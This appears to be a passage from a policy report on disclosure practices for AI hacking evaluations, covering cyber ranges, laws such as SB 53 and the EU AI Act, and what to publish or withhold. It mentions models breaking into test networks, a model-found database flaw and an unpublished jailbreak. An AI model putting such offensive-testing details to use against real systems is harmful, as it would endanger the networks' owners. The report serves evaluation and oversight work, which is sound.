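- **Independent results:** Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark.
- **Disagreement:** Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

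Developers did worse than outsiders. In cases where both had reported results, developers had filled in 0.0% of the fields and third parties 16.6%.

The first figure may overstate the problem, because a single missing setting is enough to count. That setting could be the token limit, which can change a hacking score a great deal, or the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are and may matter much less. A setting might also appear in the original report but be missing from the database. The study's own numbers also differ between its abstract (10 interviews and 101,843 results) and its introduction (12 interviews and 101,955 results).

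The lack of independent checks is a particular problem for private hacking tests. Anyone can rerun a public benchmark and may fail to reproduce a published score. If AISI doesn't share Zero Energy, nobody else can repeat the 12 runs, so readers have to rely on AISI's account of them.

### Legal duties

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a report when they release a new one. In it, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, and describe how much third-party evaluators were involved. Under the law, catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

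A summary can leave out nearly everything readers need to interpret a score. The law doesn't require the number of runs, the token budget or a description of the test network. A developer could probably comply by writing that an outside evaluator tested the model on two cyber ranges and that the model completed one.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat the procedure. The governor signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that bring it much closer to California's law. The Act applies from January 2027.

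In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and document adversarial testing. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers that sign it send detailed reports to the European Commission's AI Office and publish summaries where needed to assess or reduce risks. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), Appendix 3 of the Code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate that their results reflect what the test is meant to measure, carry over to real conditions, and can be reproduced by others.

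Evidence for the second point would have to include most of the facts about a range, such as its defences and the model's starting access. But a developer can give these facts to the AI Office without publishing them. The three sets of rules apply to developers, so they don't require an outside body like AISI to publish anything about its own tests.

### Voluntary guidance

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. One of the guide's three parts covers how to analyse and report results. NIST describes the practices as preliminary, and following them is voluntary. In July, NIST released a second draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026).

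The International Network, which includes AISI's and CAISI's governments, published a guide for outside evaluators that month. The guide doesn't cover how to interpret results or how to test AI agents, which includes hacking tests. For topics such as scaffolds, it refers readers to AI 800-2 and other documents. Some of its advice still applies to hacking tests. It recommends scoring all models by the same rules, but accepts different prompts when the aim is to find each model's best performance. It also recommends recording every change to a test, the reason for it and its effect on the results. With such a record, AISI could have explained why Mythos Preview's score on expert tasks fell from 73% to 68.6%.

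Developers have described many of the problems themselves. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, acknowledges that CTF results are hard to compare because developers elicit performance in different ways. It also acknowledges that ranges may lack defenders, and it recommends basing decisions on several kinds of evidence instead of a single test. But it leaves shared evaluation methods and common benchmarks as future work, and it focuses on how developers should make decisions, with little on what they should publish.

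Outsiders need the details to judge whether a test result meets a developer's own danger threshold. In the Frontier Model Forum's list of these thresholds as of January 2026, OpenAI's "Critical" level includes carrying out new attack strategies from start to finish against "hardened targets". One of Meta's thresholds is breaking into a company-sized network protected by best practice, such as being "fully patched". Zero Energy's patches were more than two months old, so a success there might count towards OpenAI's threshold but not Meta's. Readers can work this out only because they know the patch date. The Forum also notes little agreement on what counts as best practice in security.

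### Reasons for keeping tests private

Publishing a whole test can ruin it, because later models may learn the solution in training. The International Network therefore recommends keeping questions or answers private. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and would have to redo much of that work if the solution leaked.

Attack details can also help criminals. During Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system. Publishing a full transcript of the successful run before the maker fixes the flaw would show anyone how to exploit it. The prompt for the jailbreak that AISI found for GPT-5.5 could be misused in the same way, but AISI can withhold it and still report that the jailbreak exists and how well it worked.

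Companies also have commercial reasons to keep tests confidential. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* describes the company's tests as proprietary and more realistic than standard benchmarks. If Irregular published them, competitors could use them for free, and Irregular would have less reason to build new ones. But a company that sells private tests also has a motive to label more information confidential than security requires, and readers usually can't tell whether it has done so.

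Lack of time is another obstacle. STREAM notes that developers write their reports on tight commercial schedules, often with contributions from several teams and outside evaluators, and that some past releases left only hours or days to consider the results. A long questionnaire could take time away from testing, and people who fill it in just before a release are more likely to make mistakes.

Time pressure is a much better excuse for leaving out a new human baseline than for leaving out a token limit, because the evaluator had to choose the limit before the test began. STREAM reports that a few sentences are enough to meet many of its criteria, and it provides a template. Evaluators could fill in most of the settings before the first run and add the results at the end.

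### Samples, annexes and outside reviewers

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that the design, scoring and difficulty of evaluations must be clear and ideally open to outside inspection. Full openness would lose the benefits of private tests, but evaluators can make a test much clearer without publishing all of it.

Evaluators can start by publishing one task from a private set. Reed and colleagues point out that this preserves many of the benefits of keeping the rest private. They give the example of a private set of 33 bioweapons questions in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. Without a sample question, readers can't tell whether the answers require simple facts or planning. Readers also can't tell from the label "expert CTF" what a task requires, but one complete task with a successful transcript would show them.

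The example must be typical, because an unusually easy one would make the whole set look easy. STREAM asks evaluators to state whether the example is typical, and its sample answer places a question at the 54th percentile of difficulty on its test. STREAM also shows how to redact dangerous parts while describing the type and approximate length of the missing text. In a hacking report, an evaluator could write that a model "exploited an unreported flaw in a database to run commands" and leave out the commands.

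A whole cyber range is harder to sample. An evaluator could publish a retired one, but old ranges can stay useful for months after a model first completes them. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones in July 2026, three months after Mythos Preview first completed it. An evaluator could instead publish a small network built in the same style, with different weaknesses, and keep the original confidential.

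Evaluators can put whatever is still too sensitive to publish in a confidential annex for an independent reviewer. STREAM gives credit for withheld details if the developer shares them with a third party, such as a government institute, and prints that party's statement in the report. The value of the statement depends heavily on its wording, because "an independent expert reviewed the evaluation" could refer to a review as brief as a ten-minute phone call.

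For a cyber range, a useful statement from reviewers might read like this invented example: "We spent four days with the test network and the logs of all 12 runs. The evaluator paid for our time but could not change this statement. We found no planted route to the objective. Ten of the 11 reported successes met the stated rules. We would count the other as a failure because the model used a password left over from an earlier run." Readers learn what the reviewers saw, who paid them and where they disagreed with the evaluator, but not how to break into the network.

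Some people who know a range well are not independent enough to review it. SpecterOps has the expertise to review Zero Energy, but it would be a poor choice because it helped build the range and sells similar ones. Government institutes are an obvious choice to review developers' tests, but when they publish their own results, someone else needs to review them. Two institutes could check each other's ranges, though those that often work together may be reluctant to criticise each other in public.

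Reviewers also make mistakes, as when AISI's own review missed the router error in Zero Energy. If AISI had published only a statement that the range worked as designed, the public could not have discovered that the models could reach the domain controllers directly. An outside review should therefore cover the secret parts of a test, and the evaluator should publish the rest.

### Which facts are safe to publish?

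The risk varies a great deal from one fact to another:

| Information | Main risk of publishing it | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| **Runs, successes, refusals and faults** | Almost none | Publish |
| **Token and time limits, cost** | Almost none | Publish |
| **Checkpoint, test dates, which safeguards were on** | Very little | Publish |
| **Starting access, defenders, patch date, internet access** | Very little, since the network is simulated | Publish |
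| **Exact objective and prompts** | May give away part of the solution | Publish, with sensitive names removed |
| **Attack path and full transcripts** | Spoils the test and may teach attack methods | Show to a reviewer and publish extracts |
| **Unfixed flaws and working jailbreaks** | Directly helps attackers | Tell the maker and a reviewer, and wait for a fix |

Even the facts in the first rows could do some harm. Reporting that a successful break-in cost about $50 might encourage some people to try it. STREAM calls this an attention hazard, meaning that a report can draw criminals' attention to something they hadn't considered. But most of that danger comes from announcing that a model broke into the network. Once an evaluator has announced the success, adding that it took 12 runs with a certain token limit gives an attacker very little extra help.

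Some facts about a range contain clues about how to attack it. AISI disclosed that it had turned off Credential Guard, which suggests that stealing logins from memory might work. A future model that had read this could try that method first. This would help it only slightly, since attackers routinely try to steal logins anyway. Leaving the fact out would have made the network sound better protected than it was.

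Secrecy therefore can't justify many of the gaps in published reports. AISI could say how many times GPT-5.6 Sol attempted Zero Energy without revealing anything about the network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found many sources that didn't report a token limit, which they also could have done without revealing anything confidential. Most of those evaluators probably didn't think to include it.

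*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), says that evaluators will disclose different amounts but should all share enough for readers to interpret the results accurately. By that standard, if a borderline fact would change a reasonable reader's conclusion, the evaluator should publish it, or at least a less precise version. For Zero Energy, "patches between two and three months old" would have been enough.

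Evaluators everywhere could adopt a rule from California's law. Developers may remove information from their published reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. An evaluator following this rule might write, "We have left out the attack path because we plan to use this range again next year." Readers would know that the evaluator had recorded the path and chosen to withhold it, and a reviewer could ask to see it.
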